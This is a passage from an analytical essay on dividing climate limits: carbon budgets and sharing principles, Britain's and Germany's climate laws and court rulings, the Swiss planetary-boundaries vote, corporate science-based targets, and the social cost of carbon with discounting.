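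The budget also depends on how much risk people accept. The budget of 130 billion tonnes gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. In Forster and colleagues' table, it falls to 80 billion for a two-in-three chance and 10 billion for a 90% chance, and rises to 480 billion for a 10% chance. For 2°C, the budget is 1,050 billion tonnes for an even chance and 860 billion for a two-in-three chance.

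The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated the 1.5°C budget at 170 billion tonnes for January 2026, compared with 130 billion from Forster and colleagues for the same date. The gap is almost a year of emissions, but the two groups' 2°C budgets differ by only 5 billion tonnes. The project's newest estimate for 1.5°C, in CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), is 150 billion tonnes, with emissions of 43.3 billion expected this year.

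Governments can't get a precise emissions allowance for 1.5°C. But the budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C are large enough that disagreements about their size matter less, and negotiators could divide either one.

### How the sharing principle decides the answer

A budget of 500 billion tonnes gives an even chance of staying below 1.7°C, one reasonable reading of "well below" two degrees. The table divides this budget according to two sharing principles, using CSIRO's figures for each country's share of fossil emissions (13% for the United States and 8% for India). The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and India about 17.8%. The years show how long each country's portion of the budget would last at its present rate of fossil emissions. The comparison is rough because the budget must also cover emissions from deforestation.

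| Sharing principle | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 21 billion tonnes, 4 years | 89 billion tonnes, 29 years |
| In proportion to current emissions | 65 billion tonnes, 13 years | 40 billion tonnes, 13 years |

Changing the principle for dividing the carbon budget triples the American share and more than halves the Indian one. Most of the scientific uncertainty about a 1.7°C budget is small by comparison. Dividing the budget in proportion to current emissions rewards the countries that have polluted most, although it seems fair because every country could keep emitting at its current rate for the same number of years.

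Other principles produce still larger differences. If equal shares per person also covered past fossil emissions, about 1,900 billion tonnes since 1850, the United States' share for all time would be about 100 billion tonnes. It has already emitted more than 400 billion, so it would owe the rest of the world over 300 billion. Under a principle based on ability to pay, rich countries would have to do more regardless of their past emissions.

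Each government can find a respectable principle that favours it. If the United States divides the budget by current emissions and India divides it by population, they claim 154 billion tonnes between them. If both used the same principle, they would get at most 110 billion, whichever of the two they chose. When every country chooses its own principle, the shares add up to more than the budget.

Governments saw this problem at Copenhagen. Mark Lynas, a writer who attended the final talks as an adviser to the Maldives, reported in the *Guardian* that China insisted on removing two targets for 2050: a halving of global emissions and an 80% cut by rich countries. China had reason to reject even the rich countries' promise, because a global total and one group's share together determine what is left for everyone else. If rich countries emitted 40 units out of 100 and cut them by 80%, and the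 world cut its total to 50, everyone else would have to go from 60 units to 42 while their economies were growing. Lynas was advising a country that wanted strict targets, so his account is partisan, though the arithmetic is sound.

The German council that had proposed the two-degree target published a plan that year to divide a carbon budget among countries equally per person. Germany would have used up its share in about ten years at its existing rate of emissions. Governments didn't adopt the plan, and in Paris they let each country set its own pledge. At the global level, then, governments had a way to specify each country's share and chose not to assign shares. This fits the view that the obstacle was the threat to their interests better than it fits the third explanation, that warnings failed to specify who must act through an oversight that a better-specified warning could correct.

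### A statutory cap in Britain

The strongest domestic law, Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, came before the Paris Agreement. It uses "carbon budget" in a different sense, to mean a five-year cap on the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Beament explains in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that the Act requires each government to legislate for these caps on a strict timetable.

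The first long-term target, an 80% cut by 2050, came from a global limit and a principle for sharing it. In 2008 the Climate Change Committee, the independent body that advises on the caps, reasoned that halving global emissions by 2050 would leave a little over two tonnes per person. It could not imagine a global deal that gave rich countries much more than that average. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero, meaning the country removes as much as it still emits.

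The newest cap follows the committee's advice on what is deliverable and cost-effective. Miliband (2026), the energy secretary who proposed it, set it at 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, about 87% below 1990 levels. The figure includes international flights and shipping (Climate Change Laws of the World, *The Seventh Carbon Budget*, 2026). This cap and the two before it allow Britain a total of 3.2 billion tonnes from 2028 to 2042. If the remaining global carbon budget were divided equally per person from 2026, Britain's share would be about 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 1.7°C and 1.1 billion for 1.5°C. The comparison is loose because the caps also cover other gases, but they look compatible with 1.7°C and far too high for 1.5°C.

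The Act has all four parts of a policy lever: a minister who must act, a cap expressed as a quantity, a requirement from Parliament, and a check through the committee's annual progress reports. The check is the weakest part, because a minister who misses a cap has to explain why and propose compensating cuts but pays no fine. Even so, campaign groups won High Court cases in 2022 and 2024 that obliged the government to rewrite its plans.

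The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) is the latest of these yearly checks. Zemo Partnership's summary, *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026), says Britain is on track for the caps that run to 2032. But the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Takeaways from 2026 CCC progress report* (2026) says credible or low-risk plans cover only 58% of the cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target under the Paris Agreement, and 17% of the cuts have no plan at all.

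The named minister also doesn't control farming, transport or housing, which belong to other departments. In November 2026 the House of Commons ESNZ Committee, which scrutinises energy policy, complained that the government's structure was failing to deliver across departments or provide accountability.

Political support has shrunk as the caps have tightened. Only a handful of MPs opposed the Climate Change Act in 2008, but 94 voted against the newest cap on 24 June 2026, when the Commons approved it with 238 votes in favour (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*, 2026). The Conservative leader has promised to repeal the Act, though *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes her case for doing so. Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero policies.

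But the Act remains in force. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he was "determined" to reach net zero by 2050 (Dennis, 2026, *Andy Burnham reaffirms commitment to 2050 net zero target*). A month later his chancellor announced a "new course on energy" focused on low bills (Carbon Brief, 2026, *UK budget 2026*). A future Parliament could repeal the Act with an ordinary majority.

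### What the courts did with a budget

Germany provides the clearest case of a carbon budget changing a law. Its Climate Protection Act of 2019 set yearly emission limits for each sector up to 2030, but few rules for later years. Young people and others sued. In March 2021 the Constitutional Court relied on a figure from the government's environmental advisers, who had calculated Germany's equal per-person share of a global budget for 1.75°C as 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. Emissions allowed under the existing limits would have used up most of this by 2030, so later cuts would have had to be drastic and would have severely restricted people's freedom.

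The judges acknowledged that the figure was uncertain, so they did not hold the government to 6.7 billion tonnes. They ruled the law partly unconstitutional because it did too little to spread the burden over time. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65% and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

This is instrumental use in the strict sense, because the court's reasoning can be traced to a particular calculation. It also counts against the first explanation, that such models were too weak to act on. The judges understood the estimate's weaknesses and still found it good enough to show that the plan was imprudent. To act on it, they also needed German law, which gave them a duty to protect future freedom and a government to instruct.

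International courts have been more cautious. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights criticised Switzerland for failing to quantify its national emissions limit, through a carbon budget or otherwise. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal under the Paris Agreement. It found that each country must make its pledge as ambitious as possible and take serious steps to meet it, and that a country that breaches its duties may have to pay compensation. But the opinion isn't binding, and the judges didn't calculate any country's share. The argument over sharing principles will probably continue in cases against individual governments.

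### Did the laws lower emissions?

British emissions have halved since 1990, as CAST's *Beyond technology* (2026) points out, and fell by another 1.8% in 2025, but this doesn't show that the Act caused the fall. Power companies had been replacing coal with gas since the early 1990s, and the financial crisis cut emissions just as the first cap began. American emissions have also declined from their peak without a national cap.

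Comparisons across many countries are more informative. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) studied 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. Each additional climate law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. If the effects compound, ten laws would eventually lower emissions per unit of output by about 16%. The study estimated that climate laws prevented 38 billion tonnes of emissions over the period, roughly one year of global emissions.

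That is a worthwhile effect, but the study counted all kinds of climate laws, including energy standards and subsidies, so it can't show what a national cap adds. Countries also pass more laws when they already intend to cut emissions, and statistical controls may not fully remove this bias.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is a closer test of dividing a quantity, although its targets came from bargaining rather than a temperature limit. It gave most rich countries individual, legally binding targets. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that these commitments lowered emissions within the participating countries by about 7%. But the emissions caused by what people there consumed did not fall, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target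 by a wide margin.

German politicians reacted similarly when a limit began to constrain them. Under the 2019 law, a ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly limit had to propose immediate measures. Transport exceeded its limit for several years running. In 2024 the governing coalition amended the law so that exceeding one sector's limit no longer triggers this duty. The government as a whole now has to respond only if projected total emissions are too high two years in a row. The overall targets survived, but the transport ministry was no longer singled out. Singling it out had evidently put pressure on it, and that pressure helped bring about the amendment.

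CSIRO reports that total global carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the last decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. Forty countries cut their fossil emissions significantly while their economies grew, up from 22. The slowdown coincides with the Paris Agreement, but also with a steep fall in the prices of solar power, wind power and batteries. Governments helped lower those prices through subsidies, some of which predate both the agreement and most framework laws.

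### Critics of the limit and of the budget

Victor and Kennel urged governments to abandon the two-degree goal in a 2014 article in *Nature*. They argued that the goal was practically out of reach and let politicians pretend to be organising for action. They considered average surface temperature a poor measure because it had risen little since 1998 while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They proposed tracking several "vital signs" instead, including carbon dioxide concentrations and ocean heat content.

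Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in Potsdam, replied that short-term fluctuations in surface temperature are small compared with two degrees, and that surface temperature is more closely related than ocean heat to the harm people suffer. Later data support him on measurement. Forster and colleagues find that observed warming in 2025 differed from their estimate of human-caused warming by only 0.02°C. The political criticism of the target has held up better. Gulf News reports that in September 2026 the UN declared that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years. But a list of vital signs would be even harder to turn into national duties, because no country controls the heat content of the ocean.

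*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) accepts temperature as the best quantity for a global target, but points out that no scientific assessment has shown two degrees to be safe. Science alone can't settle what is safe, because that depends on which losses people will tolerate. The history of the half degree supports this. Governments can still reasonably use the limit, since speed limits also rest on judgements about acceptable risk.

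Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, made a more damaging criticism in *Nature* in 2015. He argued that advisers had kept the two-degree target looking feasible by assuming that people would later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. With a budget of 500 billion tonnes, for example, people can emit 800 billion and still stay within it on paper if someone removes 300 billion afterwards. Governments that exceed the budget can then assume more removal, which replaces their duty to stop emitting with a duty for unnamed people in the future to clean up. This brings back the problem that dividing the budget was meant to solve.

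This concern already applies to Britain. The Institution of Civil Engineers notes that the country's cap for 2033 to 2037 depends on a rapid increase in engineered removals, with little detail on who will pay or what happens if the technology fails. Large debts also raise a physical problem. Forster and colleagues think that removing a tonne roughly reverses the warming from emitting one when the excess is small, but some models suggest that removal works less well for larger amounts.

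Defenders of budgets can reply that a budget makes the carbon debt visible, while a temperature target alone would hide it. Duncan McLaren and others have proposed separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon dioxide, so that a promise of removals can't excuse a missed cut. Separate targets would repair much of the damage, provided each removal target names who must meet it and someone checks that they do. But they can't restore the 1.5°C budget, which will be gone in a few years at current emissions.

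### What would settle the question

Court rulings are a good way to measure the effect of a definite limit, because their timing depends partly on judges and not only on a government's existing plans. Researchers could compare Germany's emissions after 2021 with the projections officials published before the ruling, and with emissions in similar countries that faced the same gas prices but no ruling. They would need to count emissions from making imported goods, since cuts at home may only move production abroad.

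Researchers could also compare countries that have only a distant net zero goal with those that also set caps every few years and name a minister responsible for meeting them. If it matters that someone specific is responsible, emissions should fall faster in the second group, mainly in sectors where someone has to answer for a missed cap. If emissions fall equally fast in both groups after accounting for energy prices and technology, making someone responsible adds little.

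Whether governments keep the caps is a separate test. If the second explanation is right, they will keep them while they are easy to meet and weaken them when they become expensive, as Germany did for transport. Britain has met its early caps, but most of the remaining cuts involve cars, home heating and farms. If Parliament keeps the caps through the 2030s and ministers pass measures to meet them, that would be much stronger evidence for the third explanation than the halving of emissions so far.

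## Can other planetary limits be divided? National shares and companies' science-based targets

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming wherever people emit it. Negotiators dividing a carbon budget therefore only have to settle who gets how much. Limits on water, nitrogen, land and wildlife are harder to divide because the harm also depends on location.

### Why place matters

Suppose two river basins can each supply 5 units of water a year, and people take 9 units from one and 1 from the other. The total is 10, which the two basins can supply together, but the first is running dry. If a brewery in the second basin saves half a unit, total use falls but the first basin is no better off. Carbon trading lets companies make cuts wherever they are cheapest, but the same scheme for water could pay for savings in places that have plenty.

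Nitrogen has a global limit of 62 million tonnes a year, or about 7.5 kilograms for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. But a kilogram of fertiliser does more harm beside a lake already overgrown with algae than on depleted soil, where it may help feed a family.

Dividing the limit for species loss among countries by population gives shares that no ministry could use to manage nature. If there are 8 million species, the limit of ten extinctions per million species a year allows 80 a year. Switzerland has about 0.11% of the world's people, so its share would be one extinction every eleven years. A country with few species found nowhere else could also destroy most of its habitats without causing a global extinction.

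### What a country's share looks like

Several research teams have calculated national shares anyway, some at the request of governments. *National Environmental Performance on Planetary Boundaries* (2013), which Nykvist and colleagues wrote for the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, converts several boundaries into equal shares per person and compares countries against those shares.

The result depends on whether researchers count imports. If a Swiss family eats beef from cattle that ate Brazilian soy, a count limited to Swiss territory leaves out the forest cleared to grow the soy. Dao, Peduzzi and Friot included such effects in *National environmental limits and footprints based on the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2018) and found that Swiss consumption exceeded the country's share for climate change, ocean acidification, biodiversity loss and nitrogen.

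*A good life for all within planetary boundaries* (O'Neill et al., 2018) compared about 150 countries' consumption with equal per-person shares of seven environmental limits, and their living conditions with eleven social thresholds. No country met its people's basic needs while staying within all its shares. The team estimated that the world could probably provide food, sanitation and electricity for everyone within the limits. Goals such as high life satisfaction would require two to six times the sustainable level of resource use, if the link between resource use and wellbeing stays as it is.

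Such shares are useful for showing which countries consume most, but they are less reliable as guides to action. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, each person's share of water is 574 cubic metres a year. Someone can use much less than that and still eat fruit grown in a region whose groundwater is running out.

### A national share on the ballot

The Young Greens, the youth wing of Switzerland's Green Party, tried to write a national share into the constitution. In 2023, their initiative qualified for a popular vote with 105,940 valid signatures. The Swiss federal government's *Environmental Responsibility Initiative* explains that the proposal gave the country ten years to bring the environmental impact of its consumption within planetary boundaries, scaled to Switzerland's share of the world population.

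For nitrogen, that share would be about 68,000 tonnes a year. Greenpeace Switzerland estimated that the carbon footprint per person would have to fall by over 90%, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters reject green overhaul of economy*. Britain's newest cap requires a similar cut of 87%, but over the 50 years from 1990 to 2040.

The initiative had most of the parts of a policy lever. The constitution would have provided the authority, parliament would have had to work out the measures, and the limits supplied the quantities, at least for the boundaries that people can divide. The check on parliament would have been weak, because Swiss courts can't strike down a federal law for breaching the constitution. The text also left open whether parliament should use bans, regulations or incentives, so households and companies couldn't tell what they would have to do.

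The government, most of parliament and business groups opposed the plan, warning that prices would rise and that firms might move abroad. Nicolas Kolly of the right-wing Swiss People's Party said the plan would reduce the economy to the level of countries like Afghanistan or Haiti. On 9 February 2025, 69.8% of voters rejected the initiative on a turnout of about 38%, and it failed in every canton. *Voters find utopian "Environmental Responsibility Initiative" too much to swallow* (Peter, 2025) quotes the Young Greens as saying they had no regrets, because Switzerland had voted for the first time on whether planetary limits should apply to its economy.

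### Why Swiss voters refused

For *VOX-Analyse Februar 2025*, Golder, Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,437 eligible voters in the three weeks after the vote. They selected people at random from official registers and asked those who had voted whether they agreed with arguments from both campaigns.

| Argument | Yes voters who agreed | No voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The overuse of nature already has visible consequences | 93% | 64% |
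| Those responsible for environmental destruction, such as big corporations, must answer for it | 93% | 61% |
| Switzerland must take responsibility for the damage it causes abroad | 91% | 48% |
| New bans and rules would put the economy at risk | 26% | 80% |
| The initiative would raise the cost of living | 30% | 78% |
| The initiative would force radical sacrifices | 44% | 66% |

Doubts about the science don't explain the result well. Most No voters accepted that the damage is already visible. Support rose with trust in science, but only 41% of people with very high trust voted Yes.

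The Swiss vote also counts against the view that warnings fail because no one in particular has to act. Switzerland had a share, a deadline and a parliament that would have had to meet it, and voters rejected the initiative. When No voters were asked for their main reason in their own words, only 4% said that a small country can't influence the climate, and only 3% said that other countries must do more. But 12% called the initiative unworkable, and some of them might have accepted a plan with specific measures.

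Among No voters, 33% said their main reason was that the initiative was too extreme, which was the most common answer. Another 21% named economic consequences. This fits the explanation that warnings threaten people's interests, if those interests include ordinary voters' living standards. Support did not differ significantly by income, with 37% of people in the poorest households voting Yes and 33% in the richest.

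Business groups campaigned against the initiative, but their campaign probably didn't decide the vote. Both sides had small budgets, and 69% of voters had known from the start how they would vote. If the other voters split like the electorate as a whole, about nine in ten of the late-deciding No voters would have had to vote Yes for the initiative to pass.

Values predicted people's votes much better than income did. Among people who put environmental protection above prosperity, 75% voted Yes, compared with 7% of those who put prosperity first. Someone who accepts the fourth explanation, that systems-science work changes goals, could therefore argue that most voters' goals hadn't yet changed. Swissinfo points out that a failed initiative can still put an idea on the Swiss political agenda. If this one did, planetary boundaries should begin to appear in bills from parties that opposed the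 initiative.

People's stated reasons depend on how researchers ask. Swissinfo's *Green vote failure*, an interview with the political analyst Cloé Jans, is headlined "Swiss voters don't like bans". Only 6% of No voters gave bans or regulations as their main reason, but 80% agreed with the argument when the survey presented it to them. Figures for small groups are also uncertain. Golder and colleagues found that 94% of Green supporters voted Yes, while an online poll of 16,711 people, reported in Swissinfo's *Post-vote survey*, found 75%.

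Other Swiss votes help distinguish opposition to a measure's cost from opposition to the limit itself. In June 2021, 51.6% of voters rejected a law that would have made polluters pay for carbon dioxide. According to Swissinfo's *Strong turnout influenced rejection of key environmental law*, opponents pointed to higher costs, but 46% of them wanted stronger action on climate change. Two years later, 59% approved a law that set a national target of net zero by 2050 and relied on subsidies instead of new taxes.

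So Swiss voters will accept a definite national limit when it is distant and the state helps to pay for it. That supports the interests explanation, though the votes also differed in other ways. *Votes on environmental protection* (Keller, 2025) points out that environmental initiatives usually fail in Switzerland, including one on biodiversity that 63% of voters rejected in 2024.

### How a global pathway becomes a company's target

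Thousands of companies have voluntarily set limits, mostly on their greenhouse gas emissions. They submit targets to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity that grew out of a partnership between environmental groups, the UN Global Compact and others. SBTi writes the methods, and a subsidiary checks whether each target follows them. SBTi's rules divide emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own chimneys and vehicles, scope 2 covers those from the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all others in its value chain, from suppliers to customers.

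The simplest method requires a company to cut its emissions by the same amount every year. Scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C imply a minimum cut of 4.2% a year, which SBTi measures against emissions in a base year. At that minimum, a company that emits 1 million tonnes in its base year cuts 42,000 tonnes every year and emits 580,000 tonnes after ten years. If it instead cut 4.2% of the previous year's emissions each year, it would still emit about 651,000 tonnes.

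This method divides the limit in proportion to current emissions, so a company that has already cut its emissions gets a smaller allowance than a rival of the same size that hasn't.

Another problem with the straight line was that companies that started later had to cut faster. SBTi used to expect a cut of about 42% by 2030, ten years' worth at 4.2% a year, even from companies with a base year after 2020. According to SBTi's *CNZS V1.3.1 Method Appendix*, this meant 8.4% a year for a company with a 2025 base year and 10.5% for one with a 2026 base year. A company with a 2029 base year would have had to cut 42% in a single year.

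In April 2026 SBTi changed the formula so that the required annual emissions cut depends on how many years a company has left to reach net zero, but kept 4.2% a year as the minimum. Trellis reports that for some companies with a 2025 base year, the required cut by 2030 fell from about 42% to 21%.

The old rule was becoming impossible to meet, but the new one rewards delay. Suppose two companies each emitted 1 million tonnes in 2020. From 2021, one cuts its emissions each year by 4.2% of their 2020 level, and emits 7.7 million tonnes in total by the end of 2030. The other keeps its emissions flat through 2025, then cuts at the same rate, and emits 9.4 million tonnes over the same decade, or 22% more. Both have a science-based target, even though warming depends on total emissions.

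The draft methods that SBTi (2026) published for comment in June have the same feature. The line starts from a company's latest emissions, regardless of what it emitted before, and falls to zero or a small residual by 2050 at the latest. SBTi would judge success only in the target year. If the company that started in 2025 made no cuts until 2030 and then made them all at once, it would still meet its target, but it would emit about 10% more over the five years than if it had cut steadily.

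The draft's worked example also contains an arithmetic error. A company's cement plants emit 80 tonnes and cut 15, which leaves 65 tonnes, not the 60 in the draft. With this corrected, the company as a whole would have to cut its emissions by 21.7%, not 26.6%.

### Targets for heavy industry

A straight line suits offices and light manufacturing better than steel or cement, where companies differ greatly in how much they emit per tonne of product. For these, SBTi offers the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach, which brings every company in an industry to the same emissions per tonne by the net-zero year. The target is

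*target* = (*C* − *N*) × *P* × *m* + *N*

where *C* is the company's emissions per tonne of product today and *N* is the level the whole industry should reach at net zero. *P* is the fraction of the industry's planned improvement that still lies ahead in the target year. The last term, *m*, is the company's present market share divided by the share it expects to have in the target year. SBTi caps it at 1, so a company that expects to lose market share doesn't get an easier target.

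Suppose a steelmaker emits 2.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The industry should reach 0.1, and by the target year it should be halfway there, so *P* is 0.5. If the steelmaker's market share stays the same, its target is (2.1 − 0.1) × 0.5 + 0.1, or 1.1 tonnes. A cleaner rival that emits 0.9 today gets a target of 0.5. The dirtier company must cut more per tonne of steel, and both eventually reach 0.1.

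If the first steelmaker expects to produce 25% more while the industry's output stays flat, *m* is 0.8 and the target tightens to 0.9. Its total emissions would be 1.125 million tonnes, close to the 1.1 million it could have emitted without growing. But the calculation relies on the company's own forecast. If the company predicts no growth and grows by 25% anyway, a target of 1.1 lets it emit 1.375 million tonnes.

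### Targets for land and freshwater

The Science Based Targets Network, a separate coalition, published its first methods for land and freshwater in 2023. To account for location, the freshwater method has a company identify the river basins that its sites and suppliers draw on, choose those under the most stress, and adopt for each the percentage cut that the whole basin needs.

In the earlier example, people take 9 units from a basin that can supply 5, so the basin needs a cut of 44%. A brewery that uses 0.9 units there would have to cut its use to 0.5, while a brewery in the other basin wouldn't have to cut at all. Similar targets cover nitrogen and phosphorus pollution. For land, the network asks companies to stop converting natural ecosystems, reduce the area their farming takes up, and help restore particular landscapes. GSK, Holcim and Kering adopted the first targets in 2024.

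This is a better way to divide a water limit than an equal share per person, but it works only if other users don't take the water the company saves. If the brewery leaves 0.4 units in the river, a farm downstream can pump them out. A water authority could stop that by capping everyone's use, and many basins already have such an authority. The company's target then adds little to the authority's rule, unless that rule is weak or unenforced.

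### Do the companies' targets add up?

A global limit holds only if the shares add up to it. In *From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments* (2021), Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews examined seven methods for setting company targets. They found that the sum of the targets can differ from the emissions the world can allow, depending on the method and on which companies use it. The late starter and the steelmaker's wrong forecast show two ways this can happen.

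The larger gap is that many companies have no targets. SBTi (2026) reports that 9,764 companies had validated targets at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier, but fewer than half of these were large companies outside finance. Seventy per cent of the companies in France's main share index had targets, compared with 4% in China's CSI 300. Only 255 of the 9,764 were energy companies or utilities. SBTi has no finished standard for oil and gas companies and doesn't plan to begin scoping one until 2027.

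Companies can also report meeting a target when their real emissions have fallen by less than they claim. In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), Bjørn and colleagues studied 115 companies with science-based targets. Many had reported lower emissions because they bought certificates from existing wind or solar plants. Buying these certificates rarely leads anyone to build new plants. The team estimated that if companies kept using certificates at the same rate, 42% of the scope 2 emission cuts they had promised would not be real.

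### Missed, vanished and withdrawn targets

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020, whether or not SBTi had approved the targets. Nine per cent missed their target, and another 31% stopped reporting on it before the end. The success rate is therefore between about 61% and 92%, depending on how many of the unreported targets were met.

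Companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. The study found no significant reaction from investors and no significant change in the tone of press coverage, and the media reported on only three of the 88 failures. Yet when the companies announced their targets, press coverage had become more favourable and their environmental ratings had improved. A company could therefore benefit from promising a cut whether or not it later made one.

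Companies that announced a commitment to SBTi had 24 months to get a target approved. Before February 2023, SBTi silently removed those that missed the deadline from its public list, which hid their failure, according to *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets*. Removals later became visible, and Stone reports in *'Commitment removed'* that more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Diageo, had short-term or net-zero commitments marked as removed. These companies had no approved target to replace the commitment, though they may still have been cutting emissions.

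Studies of progress on active targets give a mixed picture, as Ruiz Manuel and Blok concluded in 2023 after evaluating large corporate climate initiatives. SBTi's survey of companies with targets was more positive, with 86% reporting a good effect on the pace of decarbonisation. But the companies were assessing themselves, and those that had given up were less likely to be in the sample.

### The revised standard

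SBTi published a new version of its main standard in June 2026. More than 11,000 companies now have targets, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. Companies can submit new targets under this version from early 2027, and must use it after 31 January 2028.

Some changes make targets easier to check. SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) lists separate targets for scopes 1 and 2, so a company can no longer make up for its direct emissions by buying cleaner electricity. Larger companies in richer countries will need outside assurance of their data and an assessment at the end of each five-year cycle. If such a company sets an emissions target for electricity, it must use the physical emissions of the grid it draws on, which addresses part of the criticism of certificates. But it can instead set a target for its share of low-carbon electricity, and certificates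 may count towards that.

Other changes loosen the commitment. Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, explains that companies will pursue targets on a "best-efforts basis". They must use every available means and report the obstacles they face. A company that does this and still misses its target can set a new one and stay in the scheme.

In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, a review for the NewClimate Institute, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) call the new version a mature framework but worry about its flexibility. An overall net-zero target is now optional. Companies must still neutralise any emissions left at the end with carbon removal, but the standard no longer caps these emissions, previously limited to 5 to 10% in most sectors. Companies could then promise future removals instead of cutting emissions, as critics of the two-degree target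 feared.

The reviewers also point to a clause that lets some companies leave out emissions from the use of their products, which for a carmaker would mean the exhaust from every car it sells. SBTi describes this as a tightly constrained exception that needs its approval and comes with long-term targets. How often SBTi grants the exception will show whether it is tightly constrained in practice.

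Drafts of the standard would also have required large electricity users to match their consumption with low-carbon power hour by hour. Under yearly matching, a factory can run at night on coal power and cover it with certificates for solar power produced at noon. The final version requires these users to report their hourly figures but makes hourly targets optional. Hans and Mooldijk call this a missed opportunity, while SBTi argues that a requirement could have hindered near-term action.

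As a policy lever, a science-based target has an addressee and a quantity, and its check is improving. It lacks an authority, because SBTi can withhold approval but can't require anything of a company that leaves. SBTi therefore has to keep its rules acceptable to the companies it judges. The interests explanation predicts that such rules will loosen as they start to constrain companies, and several of the 2026 changes fit this. SBTi can answer that a stricter standard with few members would reduce emissions less.

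### Would the companies have cut anyway?

Companies that plan to cut emissions have the most reason to set a science-based target, so the target may have caused little of their later cuts. Bolton and Kacperczyk's *Firm Commitments* (2023) found that companies that made climate commitments tended to have lower emissions beforehand. Researchers can match each company that set a target with a similar one that didn't, but they can't observe what the managers already intended.

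The change of formula in April 2026 could help show whether stricter targets lead to larger cuts. Companies with a 2025 base year that submitted targets shortly before the change had to promise cuts of about 42% by 2030, while some that submitted shortly afterwards had to promise only 21%. SBTi processed the change as an urgent revision, so fewer companies would have had time to plan around it. Researchers could exclude any that clearly waited for the easier rule and compare the rest in 2030. If the first group has cut its physical emissions much more than similar companies in the second, the size of the required cut made a difference. If both have cut about the same, the targets mostly recorded what companies already meant to do.

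## Does a price work better than a limit? The social cost of carbon

Governments and companies have to divide a limit before they can act on it, and they rarely agree on how. A price avoids that step. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. An official can compare it with the cost of avoiding the tonne, without first deciding what share of the allowed emissions her country should get. Emitters don't pay the social cost of carbon as they would a carbon tax; government economists use it to judge whether a rule, such as a fuel standard for trucks, is worth its cost.

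Economists dispute almost every part of the models behind the social cost of carbon. US agencies have still used it in more than 150 regulatory actions since 2008, according to a Government Accountability Office count in Global ELR's *Social Cost of Carbon*. This is some evidence against the view that systems models had little influence because they were weak.

### How economists price a tonne

Modellers calculate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models, which link the economy and the climate. They start with a baseline, a projection of population, output, emissions and warming that may run to 2300. They then run the projection again with extra carbon dioxide emitted in one year, and record how much warmer each later year becomes. An equation called a damage function converts the extra warming into lost income. The modellers discount these losses so that later ones count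 for less, add them up, and divide the total by the number of extra tonnes.

In a simplified example, the world has warmed by 2°C and produces $120 trillion a year. Warming of *T* degrees destroys 0.25% × *T*² of output, or 1% at 2°C. At that point, further warming costs another 1% of output, or $1.2 trillion a year, per degree. If 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause 0.45°C of warming, as in the carbon budget calculation, one more tonne costs about 54 cents a year.

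The loss continues for centuries because the warming does. If it grows with the economy at 1.5% a year and economists discount it at 2%, its present value is $0.54 / (0.02 − 0.015), or $108. At a discount rate of 3% it is $36, and at 7% about $10.

The discount rate matters so much because it compounds. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth about $13.80 today at 2%, $5.20 at 3% and $0.12 at 7%. Economists give two main reasons for discounting: money invested today earns a return, and people in the future will probably be richer, so losing a dollar will hurt them less. A common formula for the second reason is

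*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

where *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. *ρ* measures how much less people's welfare counts just because they live later, and *η* how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With 0.2% for *ρ* and 1.24 for *η*, growth of 1.5% gives a rate of about 2.1%, and $100 of damage in a century is worth $13 today. If growth is only 0.5%, the rate falls to 0.8% and the same damage is worth $44, because it will hurt people who are poorer than expected.

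Economists can't derive *ρ* from climate science. Germany's environment agency recommended a value of €195 a tonne in 2020 if future generations' welfare counts slightly less than the present generation's, and €680 if it counts equally.

Officials also have to decide whose losses to count. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $50 of damage worldwide, $5 of it in the United States. A rule that avoids the tonne for $30 passes if officials count everyone's losses, but fails if they count only Americans' losses. If every country counts only its own losses, nobody spends the $30 and the world loses $50. But Hahn and Ritz (2015), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, point out that most American regulation considers effects on Americans, and that it isn't obvious why climate policy should differ. So a price doesn't entirely avoid the argument over what countries owe one another.

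### The court ruling against a value of zero

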